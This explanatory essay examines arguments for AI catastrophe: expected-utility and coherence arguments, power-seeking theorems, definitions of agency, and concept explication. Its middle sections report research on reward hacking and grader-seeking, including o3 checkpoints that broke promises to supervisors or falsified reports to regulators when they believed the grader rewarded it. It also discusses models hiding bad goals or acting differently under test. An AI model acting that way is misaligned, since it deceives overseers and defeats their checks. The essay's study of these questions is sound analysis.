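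Loosemore also argues that the scenarios assume a particular design, a machine that reasons from explicit statements of its goals. Programmers could instead require the machine to check with them before acting. Yudkowsky had suggested that it might rewire their brains so that they said yes, and Loosemore asks why it wouldn't have to check before doing that. The answer depends on how the programmers write the check. "Get the programmers' approval" would leave room for the rewiring, but "do nothing that the programmers would reject as they are now" would rule it out if the machine reliably followed it. One participant in the forum discussion similarly objects that the stability of a machine's goals depends on its design, and that we shouldn't call everything a program does its "goal". When a paperclip-making program crashes, for example, we don't say that crashing was its goal.

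Loosemore also predicted that systems that weigh many weak constraints at once, as the human brain does, would be far more stable than logic-based machines. Today's leading models are neural networks, which are closer to the design he favoured. But a neural network can also learn to go in circles to collect points, so the design alone doesn't ensure sensible goals.

Language models have settled part of the dispute, because they usually understand what people mean. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) blamed fears that machines would catastrophically misread our wishes on flawed intuitions about intelligence. Thorstad likewise argues that we can't assume a superintelligence would have a primitive understanding of morality, when language models already show a good one and seldom exploit badly worded requests. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification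 argument* sets out the reply from Yudkowsky and his colleagues. They say they always thought the hard part was getting a machine to care about human values, and that a model's understanding of those values doesn't show that it cares about them.

A machine's understanding of what its developers want can still help if they set its goals after it has learned this. According to *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, early writers expected a machine to improve so suddenly that its makers would have to fix its goals before it learned anything. Its later understanding of their wishes would come too late. But neural networks below the human level seem to learn gradually, so developers can pause training and use what the model already understands to shape its goals. They then have to check that this has worked. Thorstad, though sceptical of the case for catastrophe, acknowledges that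 this may be difficult, because researchers still struggle to interpret current systems and a machine with bad goals might have reason to hide them.

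## Does calling a system an agent show that it will pursue goals?

Calling a system an agent doesn't show that it will pursue goals if "agent" has its standard formal meaning of something that maximises expected utility, because every possible pattern of behaviour can be described that way. Narrower definitions rule some behaviour out, but someone then has to check that a particular system meets them. This matters because the argument for existential risk, even without the equivocation, assumes that a superintelligence would have goals and keep working towards them.

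### What "maximises expected utility" means

Economists and computer scientists usually define a rational agent as one that chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average value that the agent places on an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast road or a slow one. On the fast road, it has a 90% chance of arriving on time (utility 10) and a 10% chance of breaking down (utility 0). On the slow road, it will certainly arrive late (utility 8). The fast road has an expected utility of 9, so a rational robot takes it. If arriving late had a utility of 9.5, a rational robot would take the slow road.

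In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when such numbers exist. They considered an agent's preferences between lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities, and stated four axioms:

- *Completeness:* for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity:* if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
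- *Independence:* if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same thing, and likewise for any other chance above zero.
- *Continuity:* if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The preferences determine U except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, as with temperature scales.

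The theorem is a conditional, like the earlier claim that anything better than humans in every cognitive domain is better than them at chemistry. It doesn't imply that any machine has preferences, or that a machine's preferences would obey the axioms.

### The robot that only twitches

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), asks us to imagine a robot that only twitches. We can easily write a utility function that it maximises. Let h be a complete history of the world, and let U(h) be 1 if, in every situation in h, the robot makes exactly the twitches it would make there, and 0 otherwise. The robot always scores 1, the highest possible value.

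AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any behaviour we observe is consistent with a utility function that ranks that history above all others. Even a rock can be described as maximising a utility function, and so can a robot that builds hospitals on Mondays and burns them down on Tuesdays. So if an engineer learns only that a machine maximises some utility function, she can't predict whether it will resist when she unplugs it, because either response would maximise some utility function.

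The claim that a machine maximises utility becomes informative if we restrict the utility function. For example, a machine that maximises the number of paperclips in the world will bend available wire into paperclips instead of twitching. But this restricted claim is false of nearly every machine and needs evidence in any particular case. Shah accepts that the argument works if we start by assuming that a system cares about fairly simple things in the world, but he thinks this assumption already contains the goal-directedness the argument was meant to establish.

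### Do incoherent agents lose out?

Many writers on AI risk have tried to supply the missing step with a coherence argument. Suppose a trading robot prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a plum and a plum to an apple, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with a plum, someone can trade it a pear, then an apple, then a plum again, charging a penny each time. Philosophers call this series of trades a money pump, because it leaves the robot with the fruit it started with and three pence less.

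AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* sets out the longer argument that includes this step. Whatever you care about, you do best by giving things consistent values and maximising the expected total. Advanced AI will therefore tend to do this, at least roughly, and maximising expected utility is much the same as pursuing a goal. Machines that pursue goals very competently are dangerous if their goals differ from ours.

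But the robot has lost something only if it cares about its pennies. If it values swapping itself, three swaps may be worth three pence to it. A commenter on Shah's essay gives the example of a desire to avoid all planning and act at random, which a machine could fully satisfy without threatening anybody. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the system cares about outcomes. The same commenter thinks developers are making this premise true, because they increasingly train AI by rewarding results that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. This reasoning is reasonable, but it depends on facts about training, not on the theorem.

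The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, raises a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. People in AI safety often cite a result that an agent is liable to pursue strategies worse than another available strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares read von Neumann and Morgenstern in roughly this way. Thornley says no theorem states this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links their axioms to a utility function, without any claim about losses.

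Thornley argues that anyone who predicts that advanced AI will maximise expected utility has to show that it will satisfy all four axioms, and that Completeness is especially hard to defend. Suppose a robot buys for a museum and has no preference between a rare coin and a rare stamp. It isn't indifferent either, because it would still have no preference if £1 were added to the coin. The robot might trade the coin and £1 for the stamp, and then trade the stamp for the coin alone, losing £1 and gaining nothing.

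The robot can avoid this loss without completing its preferences if it follows a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After trading away the coin plus £1, it would refuse the coin alone. It would still have no preference between the coin and the stamp, so no utility function would represent its preferences, but nobody could take money from it in this way. Thornley has since proposed using such gaps in preferences for safety, by building machines that have no preference between being switched off sooner and later.

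One reader of *There are no coherence theorems* complains that Thornley refutes a definition few people hold. Yudkowsky defines a coherence theorem more loosely, as a result showing that anyone who avoids a certain kind of self-defeating behavior can be viewed as having a certain coherence property. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then qualifies if breaking an axiom counts as self-defeating. If both sides give up the phrase "coherence theorem", as Chalmers's method suggests, they agree about what von Neumann and Morgenstern proved but still disagree about whether a capable machine would have complete preferences.

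Another reader, in a forum discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, says that Thornley needs a more compelling case against Completeness. But Thornley is questioning other people's prediction that advanced AI will have complete preferences, and they have to support that prediction. The objection would be fair if he were claiming that advanced AI will have incomplete preferences.

John Wentworth and David Lorell offer some support in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treat a system with incomplete preferences as a committee, each of whose members can veto any change. The members can often all expect to do better by agreeing in advance to give way to one another on certain occasions, and a committee that makes enough of these deals behaves more like a single maximiser. Whether a real machine would do this depends on whether it foresees the choices it will face and can bind itself to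 a deal.

### Most goals, and the goals that training produces

Bostrom argued in 2012 that if a machine has a goal, we can predict some of its behaviour without knowing what the goal is, because survival, keeping its present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources are useful for almost any goal. This claim is known as instrumental convergence, and Omohundro's chess computer illustrates it. It makes the orthogonality thesis worrying, and Carlsmith relies on it for his premises about power-seeking.

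Alexander Turner and four co-authors, including Shah and Critch, gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They consider a system that moves between states and receives a reward R(s) in each state s. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, where γ is between 0 and 1. V*(s) is the most discounted reward it can collect starting from s. They then define the power of a state by averaging over many possible reward functions:

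POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the system gets that reward whatever it does next, and the fraction in front turns the total into an amount per step.

Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors. One leads to being switched off forever, and the other leads to a corridor with three rooms, where the robot can choose one and stay forever. We give every state a random reward between 0 and 1. In the "off" state the robot has no choices left, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. In the corridor it can pick the best of three rooms, so its power is the average of the highest of three random rewards, 3/4. If the robot gives enough weight to distant rewards, it chooses to be switched off only when "off" has the highest reward of the four final states, which happens a quarter of the time. With a hundred rooms, that falls to one time in 101.

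The theorem covers cases where the options that follow one choice include a copy of the options that follow another. If we shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, the choice that leads to more options is better under at least as many of the resulting functions as the choice that leads to fewer.

"Power" is a stipulated term here, meaning roughly the ability to do well whatever one turns out to want. A student who keeps three job offers open has more power in this sense than one who has accepted an offer, but she hasn't taken anything from anyone. Thorstad's objection to Carlsmith also applies to the theorem, which shows at most that power would be useful to an agent, not that the agent would disempower humanity to get it.

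The theorem also concerns optimal behaviour for shuffled reward functions. Companies instead choose their rewards, and the systems they then train may not be optimal for any of those rewards. If the developers in the example give "off" the highest reward, the optimal robot turns itself off, no matter how many rooms the corridor has.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what follows if a machine's desires are random and its choices are rational. He finds that the machine is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more options later. He doesn't find a bias towards the other things on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the argument supports a forecast of catastrophe only weakly. Even a real bias can make little difference. If a machine has a hundred possible plans and is twice as likely to choose one of them as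 any of the others, it will choose that plan only about 2% of the time.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to extend the result to trained systems in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Many goals are compatible with the rewards a system received in training, because those rewards covered only the situations it met. Suppose it never met an off switch. If it has learned one of the compatible goals, and no process favours some of them over others, it will probably avoid the switch when it meets one, for the same reason that the robot usually chooses the corridor. The proof is sound under its assumptions, but one of them is that training gives the system a goal at all, which is the claim in dispute here.

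Experiments suggest that training favours some goals over others. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The program learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when they moved the coin. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than a hundred different sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features of the environments drove what the agents went on to pursue. A forecaster who knows which features stand out in training can therefore predict an agent's goal better than one who assumes the goal is random. Depending on the features, that prediction may be more or less reassuring.

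### Definitions that a system can fail to meet

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to decide whether a system has goals without looking for them inside it. His "intentional stance" is to assume that the system has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. If this lets us predict its behaviour reliably, and we couldn't easily do so otherwise, it counts as having them. A person playing chess against a computer can better predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win, and she could never predict them from its circuits. Assuming that the twitching robot wants to twitch as it does doesn't help us predict its twitches, because we would already need a list of them to know what it wants.

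Dennett's test depends partly on the observer. An engineer can predict a thermostat's behavior from its design, so saying that it wants the room at 20°C doesn't help her predict it, though it might greatly help someone who has never seen one.

*Discovering Agents* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2022) instead defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In one of its examples, a mouse looking for cheese takes a different route if experimenters change where the cheese is likely to be and give the mouse a chance to learn this. The twitching robot would behave as before if its actions had different effects.

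Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on what we include in the system. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will still switch the air conditioner on when the room is cold, making the room colder. It doesn't adapt to the change, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have wired it the other way round if they had known about the air conditioner, so a system that includes them does adapt.

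Matt MacDermott and colleagues measure degrees of goal-directedness in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They ask how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, more or less reliably, than by treating all its actions as equally likely. For a choice between n actions, the measure is

average of log₂ P(action) − log₂(1/n)

where P is the probability that the best-fitting goal-pursuer would take the action. Suppose a mouse can go left or right. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 1 bit. If it does so 90% of the time, it scores 0.53 bits, and if it wanders at random it scores nothing. The score depends on which goals the researcher considers. If she allows any utility function over histories, the twitching robot gets full marks again.

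When a language model fails at a task, it may be unable to do it or it may not be trying. Tom Everitt and colleagues separated these possibilities in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They measured a model's abilities on small subtasks, calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compared this with its actual performance. Most of the models they tested did worse than their abilities allowed, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. So a more capable model didn't necessarily use all its ability to pursue the goal it had been given.

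A system can also start with one goal and end with another. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave models a goal and then put them under pressure to pursue something else. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but every model drifted to some degree.

All these tests require a researcher to decide what counts as the system, its actions and its possible goals. David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that such decisions are unavoidable. They consider four properties that philosophers and biologists regard as essential to agency: being distinct from one's surroundings, being the source of one's actions, having goals and adapting one's behaviour. They argue that whether a system has each property depends on a frame of reference, which includes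 the boundary around the system and the variables used to describe it.

Agency can depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of taste. A train passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, but two people who agree on a frame will measure the same speed. Similarly, a language model that answers a single question may show little goal-directedness, while the same model with a memory, tools and instructions to keep working may show a lot. Someone who says "it's only a language model" and someone who says "it's an agent" could both be right if they mean different systems, but they still haven't said what those systems will do.

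### An experiment on what models pursue

Researchers can sometimes test whether a system has a particular goal without settling what an agent is. When companies train a language model by reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores its work. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

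*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can score well without representing a grader at all, so high scores alone don't show reward-seeking. To distinguish the two, the researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether the models' behaviour changed too.

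They couldn't simply tell a model what the grader liked, because a capable model may recognise this as a test. Instead they trained it on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers that described the grader's preferences. In an early version of the experiment they described only one party's preference, and models assumed that other parties wanted the same. So the researchers made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer double ones, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

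grader gap = rate(f when the grader wants f and users don't) − rate(f when users want f and the grader doesn't)

where f is a feature such as single quotation marks. A model that ignores both parties scores about zero, and one that sides with users scores below zero. This is what the definition of a utility maximiser lacked, a result that would count against it.

The team applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They tested conflicts over three matters of coding style between each pair of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This required training 144 separate copies of the model. On average across fourteen sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the gap between the two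 parties changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that later models were just better at absorbing the documents, since that should have affected every pair.

The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. Two copies of a model each had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish their task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

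| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's honesty depended much more than the early model's on what it believed the grader rewarded. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early model did, so it wasn't simply more dishonest. A second test, in which models could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

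To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, each to please one party. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On three broader sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model had too. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average grader gap on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

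The transcripts alone would have been a poor guide to reward-seeking. On tasks designed to reveal it, the o3 models reasoned openly about graders in about 31% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in about 40%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account of the study, describes one clear case. A user asked a late model for a random odd number, and the model noticed a stray block of text about a grader that rewarded even numbers and answered "4".

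The result doesn't show that the models pursue reward for its own sake, because a model could also try to satisfy its grader in order to protect some other aim. The definition is meant to cover both cases. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says that reward is only one of several things such a model might pursue, and that the risks differ depending on which it pursues. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the score-chasing of current systems as still somewhat incoherent. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the released version of o3 had safety training that the tested versions lacked.

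### Predicting which traits will spread

If training can make reward-seeking more common, the next question is when it will. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics. Let π be the share of a model's attempts that show some behaviour, L the logarithm of the odds π/(1 − π), and g the amount by which the behaviour's rewards exceed those of the alternatives, in standard deviations. Then

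dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant that depends on how the developers train the model. A behaviour with a given advantage spreads about 25 times as fast on this scale when half of all attempts show it as when one in a hundred does. A useful trick can therefore stay rare for a long time and then take over. Beam's developers found that they could predict changes in behaviour better from prevalence and advantage together than from prevalence alone.

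In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood published a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

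Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 practice attempts. If they all involve one kind of task, the model can practise a trick specific to that task 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over a hundred kinds of task, it can practise each specific trick only a hundred times, but it can practise predicting what the grader will reward in all 10,000. It can also practise good habits that are useful everywhere, such as checking its work, in every attempt, so varied training need not make a model worse overall. Which habits spread depends on how common each one is at the start and how much reward it brings, and developers can measure both.

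*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) made a first attempt to repeat the o3 result on another model, Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking, or the o3 run may have been unusual. The invented documents may also not have affected Olmo as intended. Højmark and colleagues had to revise theirs many times and warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. The method may also become harder to use, because one of the researchers, in a forum discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, expects that more capable models may recognize fake documents. For now, someone could test the prediction about variety directly by training copies of Olmo on few and many kinds of task, with the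 same computing power, and comparing their grader gaps.

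## What justifies a stipulated definition?

People can criticise a stipulated definition for not suiting its purpose, though they can't prove it false. A definition meant to support a forecast must pick out things that are also alike in ways it doesn't mention, and only evidence can show that they are.

*Definition*, Hitchcock's practical guide to the subject, says that stipulations can be wise or unwise but not true or false, because they are closer to requests and promises than to reports. A writer who stipulates that an "agent" is anything that maximises expected utility asks readers to understand the word that way and promises to use it that way. The writer breaks the promise by later relying on what "agent" ordinarily suggests, such as having plans. Stipulating how other people must use a word requires authority, which gets people to comply with the definition but doesn't make it a good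 one. The FBI, for example, can tell American police forces what to count as murder in the figures they send it, but a philosopher can only recommend a usage.

### Carnap's four requirements

In 1950 Rudolf Carnap set out what a good explication needs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* describes four requirements:

- *Similarity:* the new concept should apply to much the same things as the old one.
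- *Exactness:* the rules for using it should leave little room for interpretation.
- *Fruitfulness:* it should appear in many general truths, such as scientific laws or mathematical theorems.
- *Simplicity:* its definition should be short and use manageable concepts. Carnap ranked this below the other three.

The requirements can conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap allowed "considerable differences" from the old concept and gave the example of whales, which people used to count as fish. When biologists stopped counting them as fish, they gave up some similarity and gained fruitfulness. Someone who learns that an animal is a mammal can infer that it breathes air and suckles its young, but they can infer much less from knowing only that it swims and has fins.

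The International Astronomical Union's definition of "planet" is a good test of the requirements. Astronomers kept discovering objects that resembled the nine recognised planets, and they had no agreed way to decide which ones to count as planets. In 2006, in a split vote, they defined a planet as a celestial body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit, which Pluto has not done.

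The definition does well on similarity, because it keeps eight of the nine planets, but it is less exact than it looks. Hitchcock quotes the astronomer Jean-Luc Margot, who points out that no planet can completely clear its neighbourhood, since gravity and radiation keep pushing asteroids and comets into its path. Under a literal reading, the solar system has no planets. Margot says the astronomers meant that a planet must dominate its surroundings, and he proposed a way to calculate whether a body can do so. His proposal also covers planets around other stars, which the official definition excludes because they don't orbit the Sun.

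People disagree most about fruitfulness. The planetary scientist Phil Metzger objects that Neptune's orbit shifted several billion years ago, so by the official definition it was a planet, then wasn't, then was again, although its composition hadn't changed. An Earth-sized body could also count as a dwarf planet in one place while a much smaller body counted as a full planet in another. Hitchcock replies that these objections assume that a body should stay in one category throughout its existence and that every full planet should be larger than every dwarf, and that an astronomer could reject these assumptions.

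Each position makes sense for a different kind of research. Researchers who study how orbits develop need to know which bodies dominate their surroundings, while those who study volcanoes or mountains learn more from whether a body is round, because roundness shows that it is massive enough for gravity to have reshaped it. For the second group, a definition without the clearing condition would be simpler and more fruitful, though it would add many planets. The vote settled what the Union would call a planet, but it couldn't determine which concept would help scientists more. Metzger says his colleagues never stopped calling bodies like Pluto planets.

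### Does explication change the subject?

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one can't solve a problem stated in everyday terms and would only "change the subject". Suppose someone asks whether a chatbot understands her, and an engineer defines "understanding" as a score above 90% on a reading test. The engineer can then find out whether the chatbot meets that definition, but the result doesn't answer her question.

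Strawson also thought that anyone who recommends an explication faces a dilemma. To show that the new concept is worth having, they must explain how it relates to the old one, which requires a good grasp of the old one. But if they can grasp the old concept exactly, it's unclear why they need to replace it.

In his reply, Carnap compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many purposes but too crude for some. A scientist who needs a slice of tissue thin enough to see through uses a microtome instead, without claiming that it shows what a pocketknife really is. The comparison also suggests an answer to the dilemma, because people can know well enough what a tool is for without an exact description of it. Carnap thought people could use examples, counterexamples and synonyms to make an old concept clear enough for practical purposes. Before thermometers existed, people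 could tell that boiling water was hotter than snow. That rough knowledge was enough to check whether early thermometers worked, though not enough to measure temperature.

W. V. O. Quine judged an explication by whether the new expression does what people used the troublesome one to do, rather than by whether it preserves the old meaning. His example was the ordered pair, which mathematicians use only to keep track of two things and their order. Norbert Wiener and Kazimierz Kuratowski each defined the pair as a different set. Both definitions pass Quine's test, so a mathematician can choose either, though at most one could be right if an explication had to reveal what a pair really is. Carnap adopted Quine's way of judging explications in his reply to Strawson.

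Quine's test is easy to apply to the ordered pair because mathematicians agree about what an ordered pair is for. People use "intelligence" to praise students, select employees, compare species and forecast what machines will do, and a definition that suits one of these purposes may suit the others badly. So Strawson's objection is sometimes right. It applies to anyone who asks whether machines will be wise, stipulates that wisdom is accurate prediction, and concludes that they will be. It has little force against a forecast that people will lose control of their machines, because whether they will depends on what machines and people do. A writer may use any concept of intelligence that helps to answer that question, provided that they don't switch back to the everyday sense in the conclusion.

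### Green, grue and prediction

Carnap measured a concept's fruitfulness by the number of general truths it appears in, but it is easy to produce uninformative general truths, such as "All planets are planets or teapots". A forecaster needs generalisations that continue to hold in new cases.

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that an exact concept can be useless for this purpose. With a date added, his example goes as follows. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. Every one of them is also grue, because someone examined it before 2030 and it was green. The same stones therefore seem to support two generalisations equally well:

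- All emeralds are green.
- All emeralds are grue.

But if a miner digs up a new emerald in 2031, the first generalisation implies that it will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

Nobody expects blue emeralds, yet the definition of "grue" breaks no logical rule. It is conservative, and we can always replace the word with its definition. We might object that "grue" mentions a date and "green" doesn't. Goodman answered with a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue and examined before 2030, or green and not examined before then. Someone who grew up with these two words would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", and would object that "green" mentions a date.

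Goodman concluded that "green" differs from "grue" in how people have used it. He called "green" entrenched because people have relied on it in a great many predictions, which they have not done with "grue". This is little help with a new term. Goodman let new terms inherit some entrenchment from related older ones, so "superintelligence" might inherit some from "intelligence". But people have used "intelligence" mainly to predict the behaviour of other people and of animals, and whether that record carries over to machines is part of the dispute.

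A practical version of the puzzle arises in safety testing. Suppose a machine has obeyed every instruction that testers gave it. The results fit the hypothesis that it always obeys no better than the hypothesis that it obeys only during tests. We know of nothing that would make emeralds found after 2030 different, but a machine might be able to recognise a test and have a reason to behave differently in one. The testers therefore have to take the second hypothesis seriously, and they can choose between the two only by finding out what causes the machine to obey.

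### Why some traits go together

Many philosophers think causes also explain why some concepts are projectible, meaning that they support inferences to new cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke held that all the properties of gold depend on the constitution of its invisible parts. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample can expect the next to have the same melting point, because the atoms are of the same kind. This kind of inference can fail for jade. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim pointed out that people use the name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but have different compositions. Someone who had tested a thousand pieces of jadeite might conclude that all jade is rich in sodium, and would be wrong about nephrite.

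Gold and jadeite are natural kinds, groups that reflect how the world works and not just how people find it convenient to sort things. Few kinds outside chemistry have a single hidden structure that every member shares. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a natural kind can instead be a cluster of traits that some mechanism tends to keep together. Robins, for example, have similar feathers, songs and nests because they share ancestors and breed with one another. A robin can lack a typical trait, such as the ability to fly, and still be a robin. Because the traits tend to occur together, a birdwatcher who identifies a robin by its breast can also predict a good deal about its eggs.

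A linking premise about machines needs the same sort of support. Suppose researchers call a machine "advanced" if it passes at least nine of ten tests, none of which involves hacking, and they want to know whether advanced machines can hack. There are two possible cases.

In one, the abilities have a common cause. Half of all machines have a broad skill, such as planning, which gives them a 90% chance of passing each test and a 90% chance of being able to hack. The other half lack the skill and have a 10% chance of each. Apart from the effect of this skill, the abilities are independent. A machine without the skill would pass nine tests only about once in a hundred million attempts, so almost every advanced machine has the skill, and 90% of advanced machines can hack.

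In the other, the abilities are independent, and each machine has a 50% chance of having each one. Half of all machines can hack, as before, but now only half of the advanced ones can. The researchers have the same definition, and perhaps the same test scores, in both cases. Yet calling a machine "advanced" is a good reason to expect that it can hack in the first case and no reason in the second.

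Researchers sometimes use one name for things that may not form a cluster. According to Hitchcock, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer complained that his colleagues use the term "availability heuristic" for five vaguely described mental processes that don't seem to be correlated. If they aren't, researchers can't use an experiment on one of them to predict the other four.

The abilities in a real cluster can also stop occurring together when their cause changes. Before electronic calculators, someone who could multiply long numbers quickly and accurately was probably good at other parts of arithmetic too, because both came from talent and schooling. Calculators multiply better than people do but can't solve a simple word problem about sharing apples. Abilities that go together in people may therefore go together in machines for some other reason, or not at all, and a forecaster has to examine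 machines to find out. This applies equally to the alarming inference that a machine skilled at science will be skilled at deception and to the hopeful one that it will have good moral judgement.

### What does a test measure?

Researchers can look for such clusters only if they can measure the traits. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl asked how anyone can know that a test measures what its users say it does. Psychologists call this property of a test construct validity.

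The question is easy to answer when the test can be checked against something independent. An employer can compare the results of a typing test with how fast people type at work. But nobody has an independent measure of anxiety or intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing a measure together with a theory of what it is meant to measure. A theory of anxiety, for instance, might imply that people are more anxious the day before surgery than a month after it, that a sedative calms them, and that two questionnaires about anxiety give similar results. They called a web of such connections a nomological network. If the scores on a new questionnaire follow the expected pattern, psychologists gain confidence in both the questionnaire and the theory. If they don't, the questionnaire may measure something else, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been faulty, and psychologists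 need further studies to find out which.

Developers can treat a test of machine reasoning the same way. If the test measures general reasoning, a model that scores well should still score well when the names and numbers in the questions change, and it should do better than low-scoring models on unfamiliar problems. If its score drops sharply when those details change, the test was probably measuring the model's memory of similar questions.

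A measure can give the same score every time and still be wrong. Hitchcock's example is a bathroom scale that nobody has set to zero, which shows the same wrong weight whenever a person steps on it. Psychologists call such a measure "reliable", meaning only that it is consistent, but most people take a reliable test to be one they can trust. The philosopher Robert Ennis calls this *impact equivocation*, where a technical term misleads people as an equivocation would, even if nobody intends to deceive them. Critch and Krueger's special sense of "misaligned" could mislead readers in the same way.

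In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. Taken as a stipulation, his definition makes it impossible for an intelligence test to measure the wrong thing, but calling a high scorer intelligent then means only that she scored highly. A university that wants to know whether she will do well in its courses needs a linking premise that high scorers tend to do well, supported by evidence about how earlier ones did.

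The definition also makes tests impossible to correct. If each test defines its own kind of intelligence, two tests that rank people differently are measuring different things, so the difference isn't evidence that either is wrong. Early thermometers also gave conflicting readings, but scientists could improve them because they didn't define temperature as whatever a particular instrument showed.

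Boring recognized most of this himself. He called his definition narrow and offered it as a starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He also wished they had chosen a more technical word, because people ordinarily mean much more by "intelligence".

### Different purposes tolerate different errors

A concept that passes all these tests may still be right for one purpose and wrong for another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which companies, forecasters and regulators define in incompatible ways. The paper distinguishes four purposes that a definition of AGI might serve. The everyday examples in the table are not from the paper.

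| Purpose | What the definition must do | What it can tolerate | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling whether a threshold has been met | Lead independent experts to the same verdict | Very little vagueness and few false positives | The terms of a contract |
| Triggering precautions early | Apply before the danger is certain | False alarms | A smoke detector |
| Letting people talk to each other | Give them a shared vocabulary | Vagueness | "Middle-aged" |
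| Forecasting | Connect with trends that people can measure | Being unsuitable as a public standard | A chess rating |

A word that causes no trouble in a kitchen can be too vague when someone has to give a verdict. In an American case from 1960, a company had ordered chickens, expecting young birds for frying, and received older ones fit only for stewing. The contract didn't define "chicken", so the buyer and the seller went to court over what it meant.

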